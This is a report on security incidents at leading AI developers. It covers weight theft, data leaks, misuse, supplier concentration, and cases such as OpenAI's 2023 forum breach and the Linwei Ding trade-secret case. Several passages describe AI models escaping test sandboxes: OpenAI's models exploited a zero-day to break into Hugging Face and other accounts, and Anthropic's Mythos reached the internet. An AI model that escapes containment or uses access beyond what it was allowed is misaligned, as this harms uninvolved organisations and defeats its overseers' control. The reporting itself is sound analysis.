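# Security incidents at leading AI companies: the record of breaches and misuse, the concentration of AI development, and how incidents are disclosed

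## What the leading AI companies hold, and what counts as a security incident

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Businesses and public bodies use these companies' models for a growing share of their work, so a security failure at one of them can affect people well beyond its staff and shareholders. Since 2023, outsiders have broken into frontier developers, customers have used the models against other people, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. "Security incident" covers all of these, although the victims and the people who find out first vary considerably between cases.

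### The companies

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary for Fortune, counts seven American companies. Three began as model makers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), and four are technology groups that came to models later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX's AI unit. Gul regards the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is consistent with rankings from late 2026. On 17 November the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Places below the top two change fast. In the early September edition of the same index, Artificial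 Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third and Google seventh, behind two Chinese companies.

China's list is much longer. Gul names about fifteen companies with their own model families, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own computers.

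How far the Chinese companies trail depends on the measure used. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October with harder, mostly private tests. On the new version, the best model from an open-weight developer, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 against the leader's 58. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best models that anyone could download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32. On the previous version, the best open-weight model had been 3 points behind the leader. The research group Epoch AI, using a different composite score, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

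Few companies are at the frontier, mostly because of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings made a comparison possible, spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods. Part of such spending goes on data, since developers now use models to generate training material as well as collecting it. In a 2024 study of models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 per cent of development cost to hardware and 29 to 49 per cent to researchers and engineers, and found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, represents about $35 billion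 of capital and draws about 1.1 gigawatts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. Meituan's entry suggests that a position some way behind the frontier costs far less.

### What an attacker could want

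When training succeeds, all this spending produces a set of numbers called model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, describes them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI". They are stored as computer files, which can be copied. Anyone with a copy and enough specialised chips to run it can use the model without paying its developer, and the developer can't see what they use it for. A thief can also train the model further, including to stop it from refusing to help with crime. The developer has no way to recall stolen weights.

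Intruders might alter a model's weights as well as steal them. In an article about the RAND report, SecurityWeek gave the example of a model controlling a factory process that begins to make errors after its weights are changed. The article also described a risk from theft that doesn't depend on frontier capability, in which a criminal with a copy of a bank's fraud-detection model could study what it catches and what it misses. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The report sets five levels of protection against these attackers.

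Training methods are also worth stealing. According to Denain and Wu, only about a tenth of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 went on the final training runs for released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A rival that learned which experiments had worked could avoid much of that spending. It would still have to train its own model, so stolen methods are less valuable than stolen weights to someone in a hurry, but they may be more valuable to a company that plans to compete for years, because they also apply to the next model. Denain and Wu are cautious about how much this matters in practice, because they had only three companies to compare and found no firm evidence that followers spend proportionately less on exploration.

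Some of this knowledge leaks out without a break-in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models in this way.

An unreleased model is valuable to a thief both for its weights and because outsiders don't yet know what it can do. Developers normally have stronger models in their laboratories than on sale, and may not yet have added the protections these models get before release. A state that obtained one would gain some months on its rivals, and could attack with abilities that defenders elsewhere had never been able to test. OpenAI seems to take this risk seriously. After an internal research prototype took part in the July 2026 break-in, the company deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access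 to it (OpenAI, 2026).

Customer conversations are valuable to thieves because people type unreleased source code, draft contracts, medical worries and sometimes passwords into AI systems. A thief can use this material for blackmail, fraud or industrial espionage, or to break into the customer's own network. Even a list of customers is valuable. The security specialist Ilia Kolochenko, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, said hackers look for information about an AI company's clients and how different industries use its products, as well as research know-how, models and sources of training data. Kolochenko added that a capable intruder might also leave a backdoor and later disrupt the company's operations or shut them down.

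An attacker may also want only to use a model with its safeguards off. This takes less effort than stealing the weights, and for someone planning a hacking campaign it could be nearly as useful while the access lasted.

### How customers reach a model, and what stands between them

Most customers never hold a copy of the model they use. A person types into an app, or a company's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to call on another. The model runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and only the answer is sent back. This arrangement, called hosted access, is convenient for customers and is also a security measure. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI explaining in October 2023 that it offered outsiders its most capable models through an API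 so that weights and source code "remain controlled". At that time, Microsoft, its technology partner, was the only outsider that also received the weights.

A developer that hosts its model can apply several safeguards to its use. It can train the model to refuse certain kinds of help, use separate programs called classifiers to detect and block dangerous activity, and have staff review suspicious accounts and close them. The classifiers and staff review are part of the developer's service and separate from the model's weights, so anyone running downloaded or stolen weights can leave them out.

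Safeguards of this kind cannot easily distinguish attackers from defenders, since both ask about the same flaws. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for others, ran into this problem while under attack in July 2026. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the company's staff first turned to a leading American model for help, found that its guardrails obstructed their work, and switched to an open-weight model from Z.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to ease the problem by giving vetted partners versions of their models with looser limits on hacking. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme, called trusted access, after the attack. These schemes help defenders but also create accounts that hackers would want to take over.

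Developers remove safeguards on purpose in one other setting, when they measure a model's hacking ability. If the model refuses a task, or a classifier stops it halfway, the tester learns little about what the model could have done. Developers need to know this before release, because some customers will find ways round the safeguards, and a thief with the weights would not face all of them. In its tests in July 2026, OpenAI ran its models without the classifiers it uses for the public and with their tendency to refuse turned down, which it said was to estimate the most they could do.

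The remaining safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. In an ordinary product, the model's training, the classifiers and the account checks also stand in the way of a dangerous action. Much more depends on the isolation in a hacking test with the safeguards off, where the model is also instructed to look for weaknesses in computer systems. Complete isolation is awkward, because a model doing realistic work needs to install software. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection and allowed only software installation, through an internal intermediary server. The models found a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in that server's software and used it to get out. Kahn and Forlini note that Anthropic had also reported an escape, in which its Mythos model reached the internet from a sandbox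 and emailed a researcher.

### Four kinds of incident

The first kind is intrusion, in which outsiders gain unauthorised access to a company's systems or data. In early 2023, for example, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. Intrusion directly harms the company, and also its customers if the intruder reaches their data. The company is the most likely to notice, but it may not, because copying a file leaves the original in place. SecurityWeek warned that thieves could take and misuse model weights "without anyone being aware". A company that notices an intrusion and finds that no customers were affected can often keep it private. OpenAI told its employees and board about the forum breach in April 2023 but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to have no ties to a government. The New York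 Times reported the breach the following year.

In a second kind of incident, information leaks through someone with legitimate access, such as an insider or supplier, or through a mistake, with or without an attacker. In March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations. Researchers who study the theft of model weights also worry about deliberate leaks. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the RAND report's lead author, covers routes from human insiders to supply-chain compromises, in which an attacker reaches a company through a vendor or software component it relies on. Many of these leaks harm customers, and the developer may be the last to know. A supplier may find the problem in its own systems first and then decide when to tell the developer. Users would not see an employee quietly copying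 documents, but they can publish an error that appears on their screens, as it did in March 2023, and the developer then has little choice about whether to respond.

Misuse differs from both in that the company's systems can work as designed. Customers, or people posing as customers, use a model to attack somebody else. ITPro reported that in 2024 OpenAI closed accounts linked to five covert campaigns to sway public opinion or political outcomes, two of which it traced to Russia and one each to China, Iran and Israel. The victims may never have dealt with OpenAI. They may notice a fraudulent email or a break-in, but they can rarely tell whether a model helped, or whose. The developer can tell because the requests passed through its data centres. Public knowledge of misuse therefore depends heavily on what developers look for in their own records and choose to publish. With open-weight models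 even that source is missing, since no developer sees the requests.

In a testing incident, a model under test acts without authorisation on real systems outside the test. The clearest example is the July 2026 case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal hacking evaluations, OpenAI's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Testing incidents harm organisations that never agreed to take part. In this case they included Hugging Face and a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

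Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI, which was running the test, made contact. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach a week after it happened. On 16 July Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The public learned that the attack had begun as a test only on 21 July, when OpenAI identified the models as its own. The developer may notice smaller intrusions first. While reviewing its records, OpenAI found that the models had also used publicly exposed login details to enter a handful of accounts on other online services, and it began notifying the services' owners. When a victim misses an intrusion, both the victim and the public depend on the developer to search its logs and report what it finds.

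## 2003 to 2024: the argument that dependence on a few suppliers makes failures larger

In 2003, security specialists warned that a failure at Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran most of the world's computers, could stop much of the economy. Researchers later extended this concern to hiring software and AI models. The opposing view is that a few large suppliers are easier to defend and supervise than many small ones.

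### Identical computers

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and five other specialists (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk, whatever the quality of its products. A trade group that had warned against software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft published the report, but said that it and the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

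Geer and colleagues argued that an attack on computers threatens a whole society only if it hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or spreads by itself from machine to machine, as the Nimda and Slammer worms had recently done. They thought that a rich country could guard its few unique targets, but not millions of desktop computers whose owners knew little about security. If nearly all of these computers ran the same software, a single flaw would expose them together. Geer and colleagues called this a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one crop.

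In a monoculture, a backup machine protects against random breakdowns but not against an attack that exploits a flaw in the main system, because an identical backup has the same flaw. Geer and colleagues concluded that only using different kinds of computer and operating system limits this sort of failure.

The argument depended on customers being unable to leave easily. Windows made up 94 per cent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, and people who exchanged Microsoft Office documents had to keep using Office. The report also assumed that Microsoft's software had far more flaws than its rivals', perhaps 15 to 35 times as many, a guess based on the amount of code. The main argument holds without that assumption, because computers running the same software would still fail together even if better software made failures less frequent.

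Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. They said this would "moot monoculture risk".

### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose that 100 organisations each rely on a supplier with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and that a supplier's failure stops all its customers. On average, one organisation stops each year, however many suppliers there are. The number of suppliers affects only the spread around that average, measured by the standard deviation. For *n* suppliers that have equal numbers of customers and fail independently, the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ *n*).

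| Arrangement | Average number stopped per year | Standard deviation | Yearly chance that any stop | Yearly chance that all 100 stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent suppliers | 1 | 1.0 | 63% | practically zero |
| Five independent suppliers | 1 | 4.4 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five suppliers, half of whose risk comes from a shared component | 1 | 7.7 | 3.0% | 1 in 200 |
| One supplier | 1 | 9.9 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

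A single supplier has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a failure, so its record will usually look better than the record of a hundred small suppliers. Its customers learn little from those years about what a year with a failure would be like.

Since the average is the same in every row, concentration matters only if failures do more harm when they happen at the same time. They often do. For example, a hospital whose computers are down can send patients to another hospital only if that one is still working. If harm grew with the square of the number of customers stopped, the expected yearly harm would be about 2 units with 100 independent suppliers, 21 with five and 100 with one.

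On these figures, the cap that Geer and colleagues proposed seems to leave much of the risk in place. With two equal suppliers, a total stoppage becomes much rarer, at 1 in 10,000 in any year, but the standard deviation is still 7.0 and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that at least half the organisations stop.

A component that all five suppliers share, such as a data centre or a security program, matters more than the number of suppliers. In the table, it accounts for half of each supplier's 1 per cent risk, which raises the chance of a total stoppage from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 200. Even if it accounted for only a tenth of the risk, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. Adding suppliers that use the same component barely reduces the standard deviation, which would still be 7.1 with a hundred of them. Customers who spread their business among several companies may therefore be much less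 protected than they think.

### Do shared parts produce shared failures?

Researchers can test whether suppliers fail independently. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues did so for AI systems that make decisions about people. They were concerned that a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because employers used similar screening software. They hypothesized that systems built from the same components, such as training data, would more often fail the same people.

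Their measure divides how often all the systems fail the same person by how often this would happen by chance. If two systems each misjudge 10 per cent of people, and their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge 1 per cent of people. If both actually misjudge 3 per cent, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that the failures look independent. The same measure gives about 50 for any two of the five suppliers with a shared component.

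In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained models to predict things like a person's credit risk, employment or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, but the models trained on shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often. An employer or bank checking only the accuracy of its own system would have missed this.

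The results were mixed when the shared component was a foundation model, a large model that other developers adapt. With text, the systems that left the foundation model unchanged had the most failures in common, as the hypothesis predicted. With images, systems built on a shared foundation model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that the foundation model's much broader training had kept the systems from picking up quirks of the small data set. The experiments show that sharing a model doesn't always make failures coincide, but they used far smaller models than those of 2026, so they don't establish how often leading models now fail together.

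Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

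The proof requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must on average be better than the second name on the same list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its competitor has used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the firms' staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, even though the two hires would be better in total if neither firm used it. If the firms share a list, the one that chooses second has to take the second name, whereas its own list might identify a good candidate whom the algorithm has underrated.

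The loss can be small, about 4 per cent in one example with three candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan also described a standard model of ranking in which sharing an algorithm has no effect. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare, but it left the question open for other models.

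The harm in the hiring model comes from firms competing for the same candidates, which is quite different from a break-in or an outage. The model's result about incentives is more useful for security. Each firm can make a sensible choice for itself and still help create a monoculture that leaves both firms worse off, so there is little reason to expect customers to create diversity on their own.

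### The case for fewer suppliers

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explained why the market for the most capable models might end up with very few suppliers. Training such a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of customers grows. Chips, data and skilled staff are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected this market to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply the market more cheaply than several, but they expected intense competition in less capable models.

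From this, Vipra and Korinek derived several systemic risks, in which one failure could spread through much of the economy. Products built on a model can inherit its errors, and someone who tampers with the model's training data can affect all of those products. A supplier can also withdraw access from businesses that can't operate without it, even if there has been no fault or attack. Vipra and Korinek acknowledged that companies had not yet built foundation models into large-scale economic functions, so their argument went beyond the evidence available at the time.

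The same paper includes arguments for concentration. Developers in close competition may rush dangerous models to market and spend less on safety, and a regulator can monitor a few developers more easily than many. But a dominant company has more money to build powerful models quickly and to lobby against rules. Vipra and Korinek therefore recommended keeping the market open to new companies while regulating the leading suppliers somewhat like public utilities.

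Size can help with defence, as it does with training, because the cost of a good security team doesn't double when the number of customers does. Suppose the single supplier in the earlier example spent enough to cut its yearly chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The average number of organisations stopped would fall from 1 to 0.2, and the standard deviation would be about 4.5, close to that of five independent suppliers at 1 per cent. Most customers would reasonably prefer this, but a government might hesitate because there would still be a 1 in 500 chance each year of every organisation stopping at once.

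The argument for fewer suppliers is stronger when the danger is theft. A thief can copy stolen weights without limit, so the first theft may do most of the damage, and the chance of at least one theft matters more than the number of companies robbed. If each company holding a dangerous model had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its weights over some period, the chance of at least one theft would be 14 per cent with three holders (1 − 0.95³) and 40 per cent with ten. Ten holders would each have to cut their risk to about 1.5 per cent to match the combined risk of three holders at 5 per cent. Geer and colleagues accepted a version of this argument in 2003 when they said that society could concentrate its defences around a few valuable targets.

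However, the calculation assumes that each company's risk stays at 5 per cent regardless of how many others there are, and attackers can also concentrate their effort on fewer targets. If their total effort is fixed, and their chance of success at each target is proportional to the effort they spend on it, having three targets instead of ten raises the risk at each from 5 to about 17 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is then 42 per cent, slightly higher than with ten targets. Having fewer targets therefore helps only if defenders gain more from concentrating than attackers do. It also makes no difference to models whose developers have already published the weights.

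The calculation changes again if the companies' defences are not independent. In the extreme case, they all use the same software, and a flaw in it is the only way in. The chance of at least one theft is then 5 per cent, whether there are three companies or ten, but a successful thief can steal from all of them. This could be better than independent defences for protecting weights, if the first stolen copy causes nearly all the damage. It is worse for a service that customers need every day, because they have no alternative when it fails.

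Concentration is safer when a single loss would be a disaster and large companies defend themselves better than small ones. When the damage depends on how many suppliers fail at once, it is safer to have more of them, provided that they don't share the part that fails. A frontier developer faces both problems because it holds weights worth stealing and runs a service that other businesses depend on. Having fewer developers can therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the damage when a service fails.

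### Microsoft's hosted email, 2023

Two failures in ordinary computing illustrate these arguments. In May and June 2023, hackers with suspected ties to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

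The hackers had a stolen signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw opened "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world", according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body of officials and private experts. Microsoft believed that the hackers limited themselves to selected targets partly to avoid detection. The number of victims therefore reflects the hackers' choice of targets more than the number of customers exposed.

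The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 June, because it had paid for more detailed records of mailbox access and had written its own alerts to search them. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and then saw the hackers try other ways to get back in. Centralisation helped here because one company could close the hole for all its customers, but it also left them dependent on that company for information. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and the Commerce Department couldn't examine the earlier activity in its own mailboxes because it had not bought the more detailed records.

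The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after the manual process led to a major outage, and had not yet automated the work. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login system after an earlier series of attacks. A large supplier can afford strong defences but may not build them. This comparison covers only large providers, so it does not show that the victims would have been safer running their own email servers.

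Some of the Board's recommendations would give customers part of the protection that comes from having many suppliers, without adding suppliers. If each customer has a separate key, the theft of one key exposes only one customer. Amazon and Oracle already did something similar.

Another recommendation was to reduce diversity. Microsoft used several programs to check logins, which made the checks inconsistent and the repair more complicated, and the Cyber Safety Review Board advised cloud companies to use the same one throughout. Diversity helps when customers can switch to a system that still works, but it can make theft easier, because each extra design may contain a mistake and an intruder needs only one.

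By the end of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation. It soon realised it had no evidence for this explanation but didn't correct it until March 2024, so in the meantime its customers were judging their own risk based on wrong information.

### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

The second case involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors customers' computers for signs of attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines. The update was available for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the disruption grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut people off from healthcare and banking services. Withdrawing the update did not fix the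 machines that had already crashed, and the number of machines online did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The company attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's popularity with enterprises that run critical services. A cap on market share like the one proposed in 2003 would not have helped if it counted all computers, because CrowdStrike ran on far fewer than half of them. An airline and a hospital might buy almost everything else from different suppliers and still stop working on the same morning because both use the same security program. That program is the shared component in the earlier arithmetic, and an ordinary count of suppliers would probably have missed it.

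CrowdStrike's own checks also missed the same fault. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crashes to a mismatch between detection rules that expected 21 pieces of information and the program reading them, which received 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they used rules that accepted anything in the twenty-first position. A separate checking program wrongly assumed that all 21 items would be there. None of the checks ran a rule that needed the twenty-first item with only 20 supplied, so the layers of testing gave less protection than their number suggested.

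After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to small groups of machines first, and gave customers more control over when and where to install them. Suppose the single supplier in the earlier example sends an update to five of its 100 customers and waits. If their computers crash, it can withdraw the update before the other 95 install it. This works for faults that appear quickly, but it would not have helped against the stolen Microsoft key, which could open accounts across the whole service from the start. Waiting also leaves customers who have not yet received a security product's update without its protection against new attacks.

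## 2023 to early 2025: the first breaches, and what the public was not told

The first reported incidents at AI companies did far less damage than the Exchange Online intrusion or the CrowdStrike outage. In the cases that became public between March 2023 and January 2025, outsiders obtained internal discussions and the weights of several models, a Google employee copied data-centre designs, and faults exposed customers' conversations. The public learned of most of these cases within days, but OpenAI kept one intrusion private for more than a year.

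### A fault in ChatGPT, March 2023

At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI changed a server in a way that accidentally caused ChatGPT to show some users other people's data. ChatGPT kept account information in a temporary store so that it didn't have to search its main database for every request. According to OpenAI's explanation, published later that week, the change caused many more requests to this store to stop partway through. The answer to an interrupted request could then go to the next person whose request used the same connection.

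Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. It then found that the fault might have exposed the payment details of 1.2 per cent of those subscribers to the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few of these details had reached anyone, because a stranger would have had to open a particular account page during those hours or receive a misdirected email.

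OpenAI notified the affected subscribers. The flaw was in redis-py, an open-source library written outside OpenAI, and the company sent the library's maintainers a fix. Other companies use the library, but the flaw affected only one way of running it.

### OpenAI's silence about its staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into the forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technologies and copied details of how those technologies worked. The main account is a New York Times article from July 2024, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). It relied on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident and said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The article did not explain how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed.

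The executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement agencies. The two people gave the same two reasons: the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, and appeared to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is a fairly good one for not telling customers. People whose passwords or card details have been stolen can protect themselves if they know, but customers could have done little with the news that a hacker had read staff discussions. An announcement might also have encouraged other hackers to try the same forum. But customers and investors might have wanted to know how well the company protected its secrets, even if their own data was safe.

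The second reason is weaker, because OpenAI judged the hacker without asking the FBI, which was better placed to check that judgment. A private hacker can also sell stolen information to a government. OpenAI could have reported the intrusion to the FBI in confidence, so its reasons for avoiding publicity don't explain why it didn't tell the authorities.

Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The objection, as ITPro summarised it, was that a state could just as easily have broken into the messaging system, so it hardly mattered that this hacker seemed to be acting alone.

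OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his account from a podcast interview that June. Aschenbrenner said that human resources had formally warned him after he raised security with the board, and that OpenAI also accused him of sharing a sensitive document. NDTV quoted him describing it as a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He denied that it was sensitive, and said OpenAI had made clear that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reported that he had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after the interview.

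OpenAI's spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded in the New York Times article that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation". She added that the company had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Both sides accept that he had raised security concerns, but no public evidence settles whether this led to his dismissal. By her account, the board already knew about the breach before his memo, but her statement doesn't address his broader claim that OpenAI's defences were too weak to stop a state.

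Bourgeois's statement also confirmed the breach, in effect, about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff about it. The same week, engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI soon fixed the problem. Anyone with the app could have discovered the flaw by examining their own computer, but outsiders had no comparable way to discover the forum breach and depended on OpenAI or its employees to reveal it.

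### Leaked weights: LLaMA and Mistral

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved individually. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies quickly spread online, CyberScoop reported. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the link led to the entire package, whose largest model had 65 billion weights.

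Meta had already given copies to people outside the company, so leaking the files did not require a break-in. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Vetting recipients is weak protection when any one of them can share the files with everyone. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, and each independently had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been over 99 per cent.

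In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks and what it had done to prevent abuse. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* quotes their argument that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how little protection the model had. The senators also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models important to the company's commercial success, and suggested that Meta may have wanted LLaMA to spread.

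Supporters of open models saw the letter as the greater danger. Experts quoted by VentureBeat said it threatened the open-source AI community while Congress was considering new rules. Neither the letter nor the leak deterred Meta, which published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023 for almost anyone to use commercially. The leak would have been far more serious for a company that planned to keep its weights secret.

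The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company had not published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed copy of an older model, which Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. The copy contained a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a company identify its work. Mensch did not demand the copy's removal, but suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral.

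### Google's trade secrets and Linwei Ding

The theft at Google lasted longer and was committed by an employee. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and helped develop software for the data centres that train its AI models. He began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, the Justice Department's March 2024 announcement of the charges. Within weeks, a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China that winter helping it raise money, and he continued copying files until May 2023.

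By then Ding had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google. A Zhisuan document referred to his experience with Google's computing system and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The first indictment cited more than 500 files. They covered Google's specialised AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips work together, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took designs for a machine that trains models, and the charges did not concern any model's weights. A competitor would still have needed chips, data and a lot of money to use the designs.

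Google discovered the copying about 19 months after it began. Ding presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing in November 2023 and resigned from Google on 26 December. Three days later, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that the staff cut off his access, searched his network activity records and found the uploads. Security footage indicated that a colleague had helped him appear to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

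Google may have missed an earlier chance to cut off Ding's access. Cyberhaven, a company that sells software for preventing such thefts, wrote that a Google investigator had already been in contact with Ding but did not know about his startup. Ding kept his access for another 20 days. Cyberhaven also blamed Google's policy of letting employees upload files from work computers to outside storage. Google said it had strict safeguards and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. The FBI searched Ding's home in January 2024, and the public learned of the theft when he was arrested on 6 March.

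In February 2025 prosecutors added charges of economic espionage, which, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime in January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). As evidence of his intentions, prosecutors had cited his promise to help China reach an international level of computing power, which he made in a late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai.

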